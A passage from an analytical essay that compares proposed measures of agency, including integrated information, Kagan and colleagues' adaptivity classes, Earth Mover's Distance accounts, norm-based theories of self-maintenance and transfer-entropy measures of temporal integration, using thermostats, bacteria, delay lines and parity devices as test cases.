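| Chain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The present state of the memory cells predicts their future as well as the swap's present state predicts its own, but only the swap is integrated. These numbers illustrate the principle but are not values of Φ, which also depends on past states and uses other distance measures.

Like the chain, every feed-forward network has zero Φ, whatever its size, because signals pass from layer to layer and never come back. Tononi and Koch (2015) explain why in *Consciousness*. External inputs alone set the first layer, so nothing inside the network constrains it, and the last layer has no effect on the rest. Neither layer can therefore be part of an integrated whole. The same reasoning then rules out the layers next to them, and so on until none remain.

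*System Integrated Information* (2022) discusses indeterminism, where one state can lead to several, and degeneracy, where several states lead to the same one. Indeterminism makes the future harder to predict from the present, and degeneracy makes the past harder to infer from it. The noisy movement that Bermperidis and colleagues count as autonomy would therefore tend to reduce integration.

The theory also defines where an agent ends, which the balance measures left to the researcher. One can calculate Φ for every possible set of elements, and Albantakis draws the border around the set with the highest value. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) adds that Φ can be higher for a large-scale description of a system than for its microscopic parts, which fits the idea that cats, rather than their molecules, are agents. However, the border can move, as it did in Aguilera and colleagues' model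 and in another model described in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018).

Anyone who wants to use Φ to measure agency also has to choose a version. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) lists three main outputs of the current algorithm: a value for the system as a whole (φₛ), a description of its cause–effect structure, and a value for that structure (Φ). Desmond and Huneman do not say which of these would measure agency.

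### Whether a feed-forward system should score zero

There is a reasonable argument for giving a network without feedback a score of zero. Albantakis describes such a network as a cascade of switches, in which any border around a group of switches is arbitrary. If an agent has to be an individual, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require, then nothing in the cascade could be the agent. Albantakis accepts that the score has little to do with performance, since simulated organisms with and without feedback evolved to solve the same task perfectly.

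But equal performance is a serious difficulty for Desmond and Huneman. Tononi and Koch point out that, for any network with feedback, one can build a feed-forward network that gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs. The feed-forward version generally needs many more elements, and the equivalence holds only for a limited number of time steps. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, treat this as a problem for the theory, because it allows an unconscious system to behave exactly like a conscious one.

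Defenders of the theory can accept this, because they think that consciousness depends on the causes at work inside a system, whatever function the system computes. But Desmond and Huneman define agency by the pattern that connects situations with behaviours, and the two networks have the same pattern. If one network is an agent, so is the other, yet Φ is above zero for only one of them. Φ therefore cannot be a measure of agency as they define it.

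Defenders of this view could make the weaker claim that integration is evidence of agency. Feedback is a compact way to connect many situations with many behaviours, so an animal with a limited number of neurons probably needs it. This empirical claim seems plausible to me.

 It would still leave researchers measuring a likely cause of agency when they could study the behavioural pattern directly.

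### Kagan and colleagues' three classes

Kagan and colleagues look inside the system on purpose, because they think that behaviour can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose to bad cards, and two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. Their three classes depend on what happens to a system's inputs. In the formulas, I is the input, R the response and ε random noise:

- **Class I (no memory):** R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The gain α may vary over time, but not because of the input.
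- **Class II (internal states):** R(t) = F[I(t)] + ε(t). The operation F can change the input so much that nobody could recover it from the response, but F itself stays the same.
- **Class III (adaptive):** Rₜ = Fₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Fₜ₊₁ = G(Fₜ, Rₜ). The rule G changes the operation after each response, depending on what the response was.

A system belongs to the highest class that any of its processes reaches.

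Kagan and colleagues simulated one device for each class. A "thermostatic switch" alternates between two fixed gains. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Their "memristive bioreceptor" is a memristor that also adjusts the strength and offset of its input, using slow averages of its own past activity.

When they plotted output against input, the switch showed no trace of earlier inputs. The memristor traced a loop, because the same voltage gave different currents depending on earlier inputs, and the loop stayed the same throughout the last 50 seconds of the simulation. The bioreceptor's loop gradually shifted. They then used an input that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain in overlapping 4-second windows. The memristor's gain settled at a constant value, while the bioreceptor's rose clearly after about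 30 to 40 seconds. The delay between input and output was zero for the switch, small and constant for the memristor, and small but growing for the bioreceptor.

These tests distinguish the three devices, but they do not give a degree of agency, and Kagan and colleagues say that they were not trying to quantify adaptivity precisely. The switch is also a strange model of a thermostat, because an external signal turns it on and off regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat switches because of the temperature it measures. The formula for Class I requires that one can work out the input from the output, apart from noise. A real on/off thermostat does not fit this formula, because "heater on" is compatible with any temperature below the threshold.

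The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more, since agency is supposed to require Class III. This boundary seems to depend on which variables count as states and which as part of the rule. The memristor's resistance changes with its history, but Kagan and colleagues treat that history as an internal state, so the law governing the device stays fixed. One could also treat the bioreceptor's adjustable strength and offset as internal states, and then a fixed law would govern it too. Any Class III system whose G never changes becomes a Class II system with more states if one counts the current operation Fₜ as part of the state.

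Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference. They object that agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But their own classification appears to have the same weakness unless they can say, independently of the observer, what belongs to the rule.

Class III is only a necessary condition for agency, so the test can exclude a system but cannot confirm that it is an agent. This caution is justified, because a microphone with automatic volume control adjusts its gain according to its own recent output, much as the bioreceptor does, and hardly anyone would call it an agent. Even the claim of necessity is open to dispute, since a system with fixed but very elaborate rules could connect many situations with many behaviours, which is all that Desmond and Huneman's bow tie requires.

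### A distance between two influences

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, borrow tools from integrated information theory but return to the question of whether the system or its environment has more influence. They compare how strongly each determines the system's next state. They don't require the system to affect its environment more than the environment affects it, as people often do when describing agents, because they think this is too demanding for simple systems, which can control only their own states.

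Their comparison uses the Earth Mover's Distance. If each probability distribution is pictured as a set of piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves. For two outcomes one step apart, the distance equals the amount of probability that has to move. For example, the distance between probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.28.

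The revised version, *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), works through a single cell in the Game of Life. The cell will be alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, will keep its present state if two are alive, and will otherwise be dead. Of the 256 possible arrangements of neighbours, 56 have three alive, 28 have two and 172 have some other number. A live cell therefore stays alive in 84 of 256 cases (0.33), and a dead one comes alive in 56 (0.22).

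Two distances then describe the cell's situation, and smaller is better for both:

- **Under-determination** is greatest when the environment leaves all next states equally likely. The distance from this ideal is 0 with two live neighbours and 0.5 with any other number, because the neighbours then decide the outcome by themselves.
- **Self-determination** is greatest when the system's present state makes one next state certain. The distance from this ideal is 0.22 for a dead cell and 0.33 for a live one.

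Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands see an early form of agency whenever a system's self-determination outweighs the environment's influence. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for agency in the fuller sense.

The second distance probably does not measure the system's own influence. By this measure a dead cell determines itself more than a live one does, mainly because most arrangements of neighbours leave any cell dead. A further problem is that the clock ranks highest among the one-bit systems, as it did on conditional autonomy. It is perfect on both measures, because the coin leaves the clock's next state open and the clock's current state settles it. The gate has a distance of 0 for under-determination but 0.5 for self-determination, and the reflex has 0.5 for both. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands recognise this problem, remarking that a system that carries out every action automatically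 has no room for decisions.

They also examined ten small patterns of cells, each in about 1 million to 17 million possible surroundings. Their figures do not support their report that the pattern's influence exceeded the environment's in one transition, from an L-shaped pattern to a row of three cells. The entropy for that transition is 1.35 bits given the environment and 1.54 bits given the pattern, whereas in their ideal case the first value would be high and the second low. Most of the other transitions they tabulate have the same ordering, so it is unclear what makes this one special.

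### A thermostat, a bacterium and a feed-forward network

The researchers discuss only some of these cases, so most of the predictions in the table come from applying their criteria. The thermostat has a single threshold, and the network has fixed connections. The bacterium is *E. coli*, which finds food by comparing the current nutrient concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier. Its receptors adjust to the background concentration through feedback from their own activity.

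| Proposal | Thermostat | Bacterium | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desmond and Huneman | Very little agency, with only two behaviours | More agency, with more behaviours and ways round obstacles | Depends on what it does |
| Integrated information | Zero | Above zero | Zero |
| Kagan and colleagues | Class I, so not an agent | Class III, so possibly an agent | Below Class III, so not an agent |
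| Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands | None, because the temperature fixes the next state | Some, when its own state decides between responses | None, because the input fixes the output |

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a light detector that is the closest published case to the thermostat for integrated information. Light sets the detector and the detector sets an output, but nothing feeds back to the detector, so the two are not integrated. A thermostat's sensor and switch are arranged the same way. Including the room adds a loop, because the heater warms the sensor. The thermostat and room together could then have a positive Φ, though few people would call the heated room an agent.

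Some of the verdicts change if the thermostat turns the heater on below 18 degrees and off above 20, and otherwise leaves the switch where it is. It then has a memory, which puts it in Class II. At 19 degrees, the switch's current position determines what it will do and the temperature does not, just as a cell's own state determines what it will do when it has two live neighbours. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands would apparently have to grant the thermostat an early form of agency at 19 degrees and none at 17.

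The proposals differ most clearly on feed-forward networks. Desmond and Huneman have no reason to call a network that only labels photographs an agent, since it does not pursue a goal despite obstacles. If the same kind of network steers a robot to its charger by whatever route is open, it fits their bow tie, but its Φ is still zero and Kagan and colleagues still exclude it.

The bacterium does well on every proposal, although nobody can calculate Φ for a whole cell because there are far too many possible cuts. But the microphone with automatic volume control also has internal feedback and reaches Class III. Desmond and Huneman can tell the two apart because the bacterium keeps moving towards food when conditions change. To do so, they have to know that the bacterium is seeking food, and they can't learn that from any of these calculations.

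## The view that agency requires norms

Some philosophers and biologists think that a system can be an agent only if things can go well or badly for the system itself, and that this matters more than anything about the flow of information. For example, a microphone with automatic volume control and a bacterium looking for food both adjust to what has recently reached them. The bacterium may starve if it adjusts badly, but if the microphone adjusts badly, the sound engineer gets a poor recording and the microphone is no worse off.

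On this view, calling something an action implies a norm, meaning a standard that the action could fall short of. Someone who runs for a train can miss it, whereas a planet just goes wherever the forces on it take it. If the planet turned up somewhere unexpected, astronomers would correct their calculations. The information measures include no such standard. They depend only on the probabilities of states and inputs, so a bacterium that reliably swam into poison could score as high as one that reliably swam towards food.

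Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde discuss the tremors of Parkinson's disease in *Defining Agency*. The patient's own body produces the movement. Because a tremor is rhythmic, past movement predicts the next movement much better than the surroundings do, so a tremor should score high on both self-prediction and conditional autonomy. Yet hardly anyone would call it an action, because the patient isn't trying to achieve anything.

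Abel and colleagues could exclude the tremor without mentioning norms, because it responds little to the patient's surroundings and so has almost no plasticity. The microphone is harder for supporters of information measures to exclude. It has nothing to gain or lose, but it responds to sound and, if a loudspeaker in the same room plays its output, it also affects the sound that reaches it next.

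### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require three things of an agent, which Abel and colleagues restated as four.

Individuality means that a system's own processes set it apart from its surroundings, whatever an observer decides. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think agents cannot depend on observers in this way, because an observer is also an individual and would need another observer to pick her out, and so on without end.

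To find an agent's boundary, Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other and would run down if left alone. A cell's reactions and the membrane that encloses them form such a network. Sunlight supports a plant but isn't part of it, because the sun doesn't depend on the plant. This criterion would settle many, but not all, of the boundaries that Abel and colleagues leave to a choice of frame. For example, a beaver's dam decays without the beaver and helps keep the beaver alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether such features belong to the agent.

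Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. A gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy, so the asymmetry can't be defined by who supplies the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues also considered statistical measures of influence, including early work by Seth, but they object that such measures usually assume that the statistics of the process stay the same over time and that its relationships are nearly linear. They also compare someone who dives off a cliff with someone who falls. Except for a split second at the edge, gravity and air resistance govern both descents, so the records are almost identical, and only a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference.

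Their own definition uses three equations, where S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T

The first two equations are symmetrical and describe how the system and the environment change each other under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the system temporarily changes some of those conditions, p. For example, the diver uses a few muscle movements to leave solid ground and then falls under gravity. An agent therefore doesn't have to dominate the interaction, as long as it can repeatedly change the conditions.

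This handles the diver and the gliding bird well, but Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what as a variable. Kagan and colleagues' third class has the same weakness.

Normativity means that the system changes its interaction with the environment in order to meet a norm, and that the norm is the system's own. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

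| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of the system's own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

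Norms alone are not enough for agency. Warmth is good for a kitten, for example, but when its mother provides the warmth, the kitten benefits without acting.

### How self-maintenance is supposed to supply a norm

A designer's target for a machine would not satisfy the third condition, because the norm is the designer's. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else fixed. The norm has to come from the system's own organisation, and they think living things show how this is possible.

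A cell is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state its chemistry would reach if left to run down. Its components decay, and unlike a rock, which persists without doing anything, it lasts only as long as its reactions keep replacing them. Barandiaran and colleagues call this dependence precariousness. Because the cell is precarious, some conditions are good for its continued existence and others are bad, and it can fail to recover after a disturbance. They conclude that, whatever an organism is doing, "there is something that it ought to do" for its own sake. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that a metabolism has being as its intrinsic goal. Barandiaran still holds this view in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), and argues that in such systems norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria.

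On the full definition, an agent is a self-sustaining system that regulates its interaction with the environment in ways that help sustain it. The bacterium qualifies because it changes how its flagella rotate according to the nutrients it meets, and without nutrients it would cease to exist. Life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits and patterns of brain activity can also be self-sustaining and have norms of their own. They also hope for artificial agents, although a robot that only senses and moves would not be one.

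They allow normativity to be stronger or weaker, but their definition still divides systems into agents and non-agents.

### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask whether an organism as a whole can cause anything, or whether the real causes are its surroundings, some part of it, or the physics of its smallest components. They propose eight necessary criteria, treat each as a matter of degree, and look for the source of norms in a system's past.

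Thermodynamic autonomy, persistence and endogenous activity are meant to show that a system's surroundings do not fully determine its behavior. Thermodynamic autonomy requires a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its environment. Receptors in the membrane can then pass on a signal about a chemical without letting the chemical in. Persistence has to be active, unlike a rock's, which means the system keeps its pattern while replacing its atoms. Endogenous activity starts inside the system. Potter and Mitchell point out that a mental task typically changes activity in the relevant brain areas by only 1 to 2% from its existing level.

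Holistic integration is meant to answer the claim that some part of the system does all the causing. In *E. coli*, for example, the cell's metabolic state alters how the pathway from receptor to flagellum responds to the same stimulus. The pathway alone therefore does not explain the behaviour, even though biologists know it very well and it looks like a simple chain.

Low-level indeterminacy means that quantum physics gives only probabilities for what the smallest components will do next. According to Potter and Mitchell, this leaves room for causes at a higher level. Multiple realisability means that many arrangements of these components can have the same effect. For example, a typical neuron fires if enough signals arrive within a short period, and their exact timing often makes no difference. If changing the details leaves the outcome the same but changing the overall pattern alters it,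 the pattern seems to be the cause. This argument appears to work just as well in a deterministic world, so it is doubtful that agency requires indeterminacy.

Historicity, the seventh criterion, brings in norms. Potter and Mitchell distinguish the triggering cause of a behaviour from its structuring cause. When a bacterium swims in response to sugar, the triggering cause is sugar at a receptor. The structuring cause is what made the bacterium respond this way, and it lies in the bacterium's ancestry, where cells that moved towards sugar outlasted those that did not. Potter and Mitchell say that sugar therefore means something good to the bacterium, and a harmful chemical means something bad. Learning can also give things this kind of meaning within a single lifetime.

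A description of the system at one moment does not include this history. Any practical calculation of transfer entropy also leaves it out, because it may go back millions of generations.

Barandiaran and colleagues agree with Potter and Mitchell that agency requires norms, but the two accounts differ on where norms come from. Suppose that chance assembled a bacterium identical, molecule for molecule, to an ordinary one. The two bacteria would score the same on every information measure. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably say that the new one had norms from the start, since it would have to maintain itself like any other bacterium. Potter and Mitchell would apparently have to deny that sugar meant anything to it, at least until it had learned something or left descendants.

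Agent-level normativity, the last criterion, requires that things matter to the whole system. Potter and Mitchell argue that animals have beliefs and feel rewards, but neurons do not. They trace this to natural selection, which acts on the whole organism. When single cells evolved into multicellular bodies, most of the cells stopped reproducing, and their functions came to serve the survival and reproduction of the body.

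This step is open to dispute. Many evolutionary biologists would say that genes, not organisms, are the ultimate beneficiaries of selection. The argument about body cells also seems to apply to a sterile worker ant, which serves its colony much as a skin cell serves a body. If the ant is still an agent, reproduction cannot determine which things are agents.

Potter and Mitchell suggest measuring holistic integration with integrated information, endogenous activity with measures of autonomy and individuality, and higher-level causes with measures of "causal emergence". They name no measure for historicity or agent-level normativity. They conclude that no single parameter can quantify agency, and that systems will have different "agency profiles", which may change over a lifetime. Since all eight criteria are necessary, a high score for integration could not make up for a complete lack of norms.

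### The Kantian alternative

The accounts above treat the norm as a fact about the organism. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* (2020), published two years before their proposal about integrated information, Desmond and Huneman deny that agency is a further fact about the organism. They define an agent as a system that has a purpose, does as much as it can to achieve that purpose when its environment changes, and is itself a cause of the result. The last condition excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because the marble minimises its potential energy as a result of the forces on it.

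They then ask two questions about explanations that mention an organism's purposes. Do they work by referring to something in the world called agency? Could other explanations replace them without loss? The answers give three main positions:

| Position | Is agency part of what the world contains? | Can science explain behaviour without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neo-Fisherian, after the biologist Ronald Fisher | No | Yes, mainly by natural selection |
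| Neo-Aristotelian | Yes | No |
| Kantian | No | No |

Desmond and Huneman defend the Kantian position against the Neo-Aristotelians. They point out that whether a purpose looks like a cause can depend on how detailed the descriptions of behaviour and purpose are, but a real causal power should not depend on how it is described.

Against the Neo-Fisherians, Desmond and Huneman argue that natural selection explains some behaviour better than others. Selection may be enough to explain why bacteria swim towards sugar. But when an animal meets a situation that none of its ancestors faced and responds in a way that suits its purposes, past selection for a particular behaviour cannot explain the new one. One could reply that selection produced a general ability to learn. That would explain why the animal can find new solutions, but biologists would probably still mention its goal to explain why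 it settled on this one. Desmond and Huneman claim only that attempts to do without agency have failed so far and that this is a reason to expect more failures.

If agency isn't part of the world in the way mass is, we need another explanation for why people find it in organisms. Desmond and Huneman say that seeing organisms as agents is a "demand of reason", which rational beings could not give up even with unlimited computing power. Psychologists might instead point to an evolved tendency to see agents everywhere.

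If the Kantian view is right, a measure of agency has no hidden quantity to detect. At best it could indicate which systems need to be explained in terms of purposes. The purpose would come from the explanation, so Barandiaran and colleagues would be wrong to say that a cell has a norm independently of any observer. One difficulty for the Kantian view is that it assumes the people doing the explaining are rational agents, and it is not obvious that their agency could also be just a way of explaining them.

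### A graded theory of self-maintenance

López-Díaz and Gershenson return to norms that belong to the organism. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but that the standards one applies to them have different origins. A designer or user decides what temperature a thermostat should keep, whereas a cell's standard comes from its own organisation, which the cell must maintain through its own activity in order to last.

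They build their theory on timescales. In a cell, an enzyme speeds up a reaction on one timescale, and the cell replaces the enzyme on another. Sensing and responding to the environment have timescales of their own. A cell exists only if it replaces each component before running out of it stops the other processes.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also give a mathematical condition meant to rule out a simple chain of processes. At least one of the differences they define between timescales must be positive and another negative. But two of these differences subtract the same pair of timescales in opposite orders. Any system in which those two timescales differ therefore meets the condition, even if it is a simple chain.

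The theory has four thresholds. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed if it tends towards states in which it can survive. It is an agent if it also changes how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself. It is open-ended if it can change what it senses, what it can do and its norms.

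López-Díaz and Gershenson remove relations from a diagram of a complete cell to work out which capacities depend on which relations. Without sensing and response, the system is still autonomous but no longer an agent. Other deletions leave systems that keep traces of their past but do not maintain themselves. A single chemical reaction is at the bottom of this ordering, and López-Díaz and Gershenson place some synthetic vesicles near it. These small polymer compartments grow, multiply and pass on variations, but have not been shown to anticipate anything.

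The grades in this theory do not rest on transfer entropy. One of the proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns "interpreters", the structures that connect a signal with its consequences, such as a receptor:

index = weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains / weight of all the interpreters it needs

If a system needs four equally important interpreters, all four work, and the system maintains three of them, the index is 0.75. A thermostat would score zero because it neither makes nor repairs its sensor. Another measure, unlike this index, uses conditional mutual information. It averages how much information present sensing gives about later action and how much present action gives about later sensing, given the system's internal state and its chances of survival. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that engineered controllers could score high on this measure,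 so it cannot establish agency by itself.

Its proponents call the programme preliminary, and it does not derive norms from measurements. Researchers have to set the standard of success before calculating anything, by declaring which variables count as the system's viability. They weight each interpreter by how much it matters for that viability.

### Whether persistence gives an "ought"

The main objection to grounding norms in self-maintenance is that self-maintenance explains why a system persists without showing that it ought to. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks that it ought to burn. Similarly, a cell that will die without sugar needs sugar to survive, but this implies that it ought to take in sugar only if it ought to survive, which is what the argument had to establish.

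López-Díaz and Gershenson respond to the flame example by noting that a flame does not produce or repair the structures that sustain it, such as the wick, whereas a cell does. This separates flames from cells, but it leaves open why repairing one's own structures should create an "ought".

Barandiaran and colleagues reply more directly that the standard is not arbitrary, because the system's own organisation determines the conditions under which it can survive. A cell that stops meeting these conditions soon stops being a cell, whereas a rock that rolls downhill is still a rock. They use "norm" to mean a condition that a process must achieve, which need not have any moral weight. A plague bacterium succeeds in this sense when it feeds on a patient, even though this harms the patient.

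The reply is reasonable if a norm is only a standard of success and failure, which is probably all that agency requires. But it does not show that the cell's survival is worth anything. Similarly, Potter and Mitchell's appeal to past selection explains why a mechanism exists and what it used to achieve, but not why it should go on achieving it. Desmond and Huneman avoid this problem because they do not claim to find an "ought" in the organism, but for them starvation is a failure only within a certain way of explaining the bacterium.

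Even the modest sense of "norm" leaves open which standard to use. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. The journey is a failure if the norm is the salmon's own continued existence, but a success if the norm comes from natural selection, which also rewards reproduction. Habits cause a similar conflict within a single person. Barandiaran and colleagues allow a self-sustaining habit to have its own norms, so a smoker who lights a cigarette meets the norm of the habit and violates that of the body. They give no rule for deciding which norm is the smoker's own.

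## Whether the measures show how long a system integrates information

Temporal integration means combining inputs from different times in one response. A bacterium does this when it finds food by comparing present and past nutrient concentrations. The output of a tape machine that plays a sound back three seconds later also depends on the past, but the machine stores and delays the sound without combining it with anything. It seems reasonable to expect temporal integration of most agents.

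The source history length l, a setting of transfer entropy, might measure the span of this integration. A researcher could start with l = 1, increase l until transfer entropy stops rising, and take the last length that raised it as the span of integration. Adding older source states never lowers the true transfer entropy, so it either rises or stays level as l grows, and it stays level permanently once older states add no information.

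### A delay line and a parity device

Two simple devices show what is wrong with this reading. Both receive a fair coin toss at every step. The present toss is lag 1, the one before it is lag 2, and so on.

- The delay line outputs the toss at lag n.
- The parity device outputs 1 if the last n tosses contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Here n is at least 2.

Suppose n is 3 and the last three tosses, most recent first, were 0, 1 and 1. The delay line outputs 1 and the parity device outputs 0. If the most recent toss had been 1 instead, the delay line would still output 1, but the parity device would switch to 1, because only the parity device combines tosses from different times.

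Let S be the device's output and set k, the length of the output's own history, to 1. The next output of either device is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the present output is, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. An observer who knows fewer than n tosses can't reduce this uncertainty, because the toss that determines the delay line's next output is still missing, and a single missing toss can make the parity device's count odd or even. With n tosses the observer can predict both devices perfectly, so transfer entropy is 0 bits for every l below n and 1 bit at l = n.

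The proposed reading therefore gives both devices a span of n, although only one of them integrates. A larger k doesn't help, because any combination of past outputs also involves a toss older than lag n, which the observer doesn't know. Both curves also stay at zero before they jump, so in practice a researcher who stops at the first level stretch would conclude that the coin has no influence.

Single-lag transfer entropy, which uses one past toss at a time instead of the whole stretch, does separate the two devices. The delay line scores 1 bit at lag n and 0 at every other lag. The parity device scores 0 at every lag, because a toss gives no information about the output without the others.

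The table gives the values for n = 3. It also includes the gate, which switches its state when the coin shows 1, and a majority device, which outputs whichever value came up more often in the last three tosses.

| Tosses included | Delay line | Parity device | Gate | Majority device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 (l = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Lags 1 and 2 (l = 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Lags 1 to 3 (l = 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
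| Lags 1 to 4 (l = 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Lag 2 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Lag 3 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Lag 4 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The majority device shows that scores for single lags can also be misleading. The toss at lag 4 has no effect on the device's next output, yet it scores higher than the tosses at lags 2 and 3, which do affect it. This happens because the toss at lag 4 helped to set the present output. If that toss was 0 but the present output is 1, the tosses at lags 2 and 3 must both have been 1, and they will keep the next output at 1. Using the longest lag with a positive score as the span would therefore overestimate it by one step.

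The gate is a worse case because its state carries the parity of every toss since it started. No finite n describes how far back its inputs go, yet transfer entropy reaches its maximum at l = 1. The gate's previous state holds the parity of all earlier tosses, so an observer who knows it needs only the present toss to work out the new state. Measuring one lag at a time also gives the same results for the gate as for the reflex, which copies the present toss and keeps no record of earlier ones.

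The length at which the curve levels off seems to depend mainly on how much of a system's memory the recorded state leaves out. If the researcher recorded the delay line's whole memory and not just its output, the present toss would be the only new information at each step, and the curve would level off at l = 1, as it would for the parity device. Neither device would have changed, so the supposed span of integration partly reflects which variables the researcher records.

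### Storage and the length of a system's own history

Judging from the delay line, the gate and the parity device, a researcher should measure separately how long an influence takes to arrive, how long a system keeps a trace of it, and which inputs the system combines. *Measuring Information Processing in Neural Data* (Wollstadt, 2017) describes a framework with a similar division. It measures the transfer of information with transfer entropy, its storage with active information storage, and its modification, meaning the processing of information into a new form, with a further measure. Temporal integration is closest to modification.

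Active information storage is the information that a system's own past gives about its next state. Lizier (2014), in *JIDT*, a guide to a software toolkit for these measures, defines it as the limit of

A(k) = I(S⁽ᵏ⁾; S′)

as k grows. With k = 1 it is the same as self-prediction, A*. It covers only the information in use at the next step. A related quantity, excess entropy, also counts stored information that affects the system later on.

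Storage in this sense differs from memory. The clock, which alternates between 0 and 1, scores 1 bit. The delay line scores 0 for every n, even when it holds hundreds of tosses, because its outputs are independent coin tosses and past outputs never help predict the next one. The parity device and the gate score 0 for the same reason.

Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013), in *On active information storage in input-driven systems*, noticed the problem with the gate. They also found the opposite error in the reflex, which stores nothing. When they fed it an input that repeated its last value with probability 0.7, it scored about 0.12 bits because it passed on the regularity in the input.

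Their remedy is to condition on the present input:

I(S′; S⁽ᵏ⁾ | E)

With k = 1 this is conditional autonomy, A0, which gives the reflex 0 and the gate 1 bit. Obst and colleagues also expected the uncorrected measure to approach 1 bit for the gate if k were large enough. With fair coins it can't, because the gate's outputs are independent of one another, however many one includes. But the corrected measure still gives the delay line and the parity device 0 when n is 2 or more, because their memory doesn't show in their past outputs.

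Active information storage is still useful for choosing k. Imagine two unconnected clocks that both repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, with the second running one step behind the first. With k = 1, a 0 on the first clock could be followed by either 0 or 1. Knowing the second clock's current state as well is enough to predict which, so the transfer entropy from the second clock to the first is 1 bit. With k = 2, the first clock's own past is enough to predict its next state, and the transfer entropy falls to zero, as it should.

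Lizier therefore recommends a k long enough to capture all the relevant information in the target's own past. An even longer k may be necessary if the source acts in combination with older states of the target. One can choose k by calculating active information storage for increasing values of k, using an estimator that corrects for limited data, and taking the value at which storage peaks. For the patient with sleep apnea whom Schreiber had studied, storage peaked at k = 2 for both heart rate and breathing rate.

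### Measuring how long an influence takes to arrive

The most direct method for estimating a delay comes from Wibral, Pampu and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays*. They keep the target's most recent past fixed and slide the source's past backwards by a variable delay u:

T(u) = I(S′; E's past state, u steps before S′ | S⁽ᵏ⁾)

They proved that, for two coupled processes with a single delay, T(u) is highest when u equals the true delay. If u is too short, the source state has not yet influenced the target, and if u is too long, the target's own past already reflects that influence. The proof also holds when the target influences the source. It does not cover noisy measurements, processes that have become completely synchronised, or indirect routes through a third process.

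Earlier versions of the method moved the target's past backwards together with the source's. This leaves out the target's most recent states, so the method attributes to the source information that those states already contained. Wibral and colleagues compared an earlier version with their own on a pair of simulated chaotic systems that influenced each other with delays of 45 and 75 samples. Theirs estimated both delays to within one sample, while the earlier version missed them. *Causal interactions between amplitude correlation and phase coupling in cortical networks* (2025) reports delays of 176 to 208 milliseconds, but its formula also moves both pasts back together, so these values need checking.

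In the same simulation, transfer entropy was higher in one direction at delays of up to 65 samples and higher in the other at longer delays. A researcher who treated agency as a balance of influence and compared the two directions at a single delay could have named either system as dominant, depending on the delay.

Wibral and colleagues tested the method on living turtle tissue. They flashed a light at the eye and recorded from the retina and the tectum, a visual area of the brain. They had no independent measurement of the delays, so they checked whether the estimated delays from light to retina and from retina to tectum added up to the estimated delay from light to tectum. The sum matched that estimate to within 2 milliseconds, or 4.5%.

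This is good evidence that the method measures travel time, but travel time is not the length of time over which a system integrates information. In another simulation, with a delay of 20 samples, transfer entropy was highest close to the right value but statistically significant at assumed delays from 14 to 23. The range was this wide partly because the source had a memory, so its neighbouring states carried much of the same information. It didn't mean that the target was combining ten inputs. Wollstadt, Meyer and Wibral (2015), in *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions*, add that even a spurious interaction can have a meaningful delay. For instance, the delay from light to tectum is the travel time along a route through the retina.

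### Measuring how far back a neuron's own past matters

Rudelt, González Marx and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding optimization reveals long-lasting history dependence in neural spiking activity*, apply the idea of lengthening a history to the target itself. They ask how much of the uncertainty about whether a neuron will fire disappears once one knows its own firing over the past T milliseconds:

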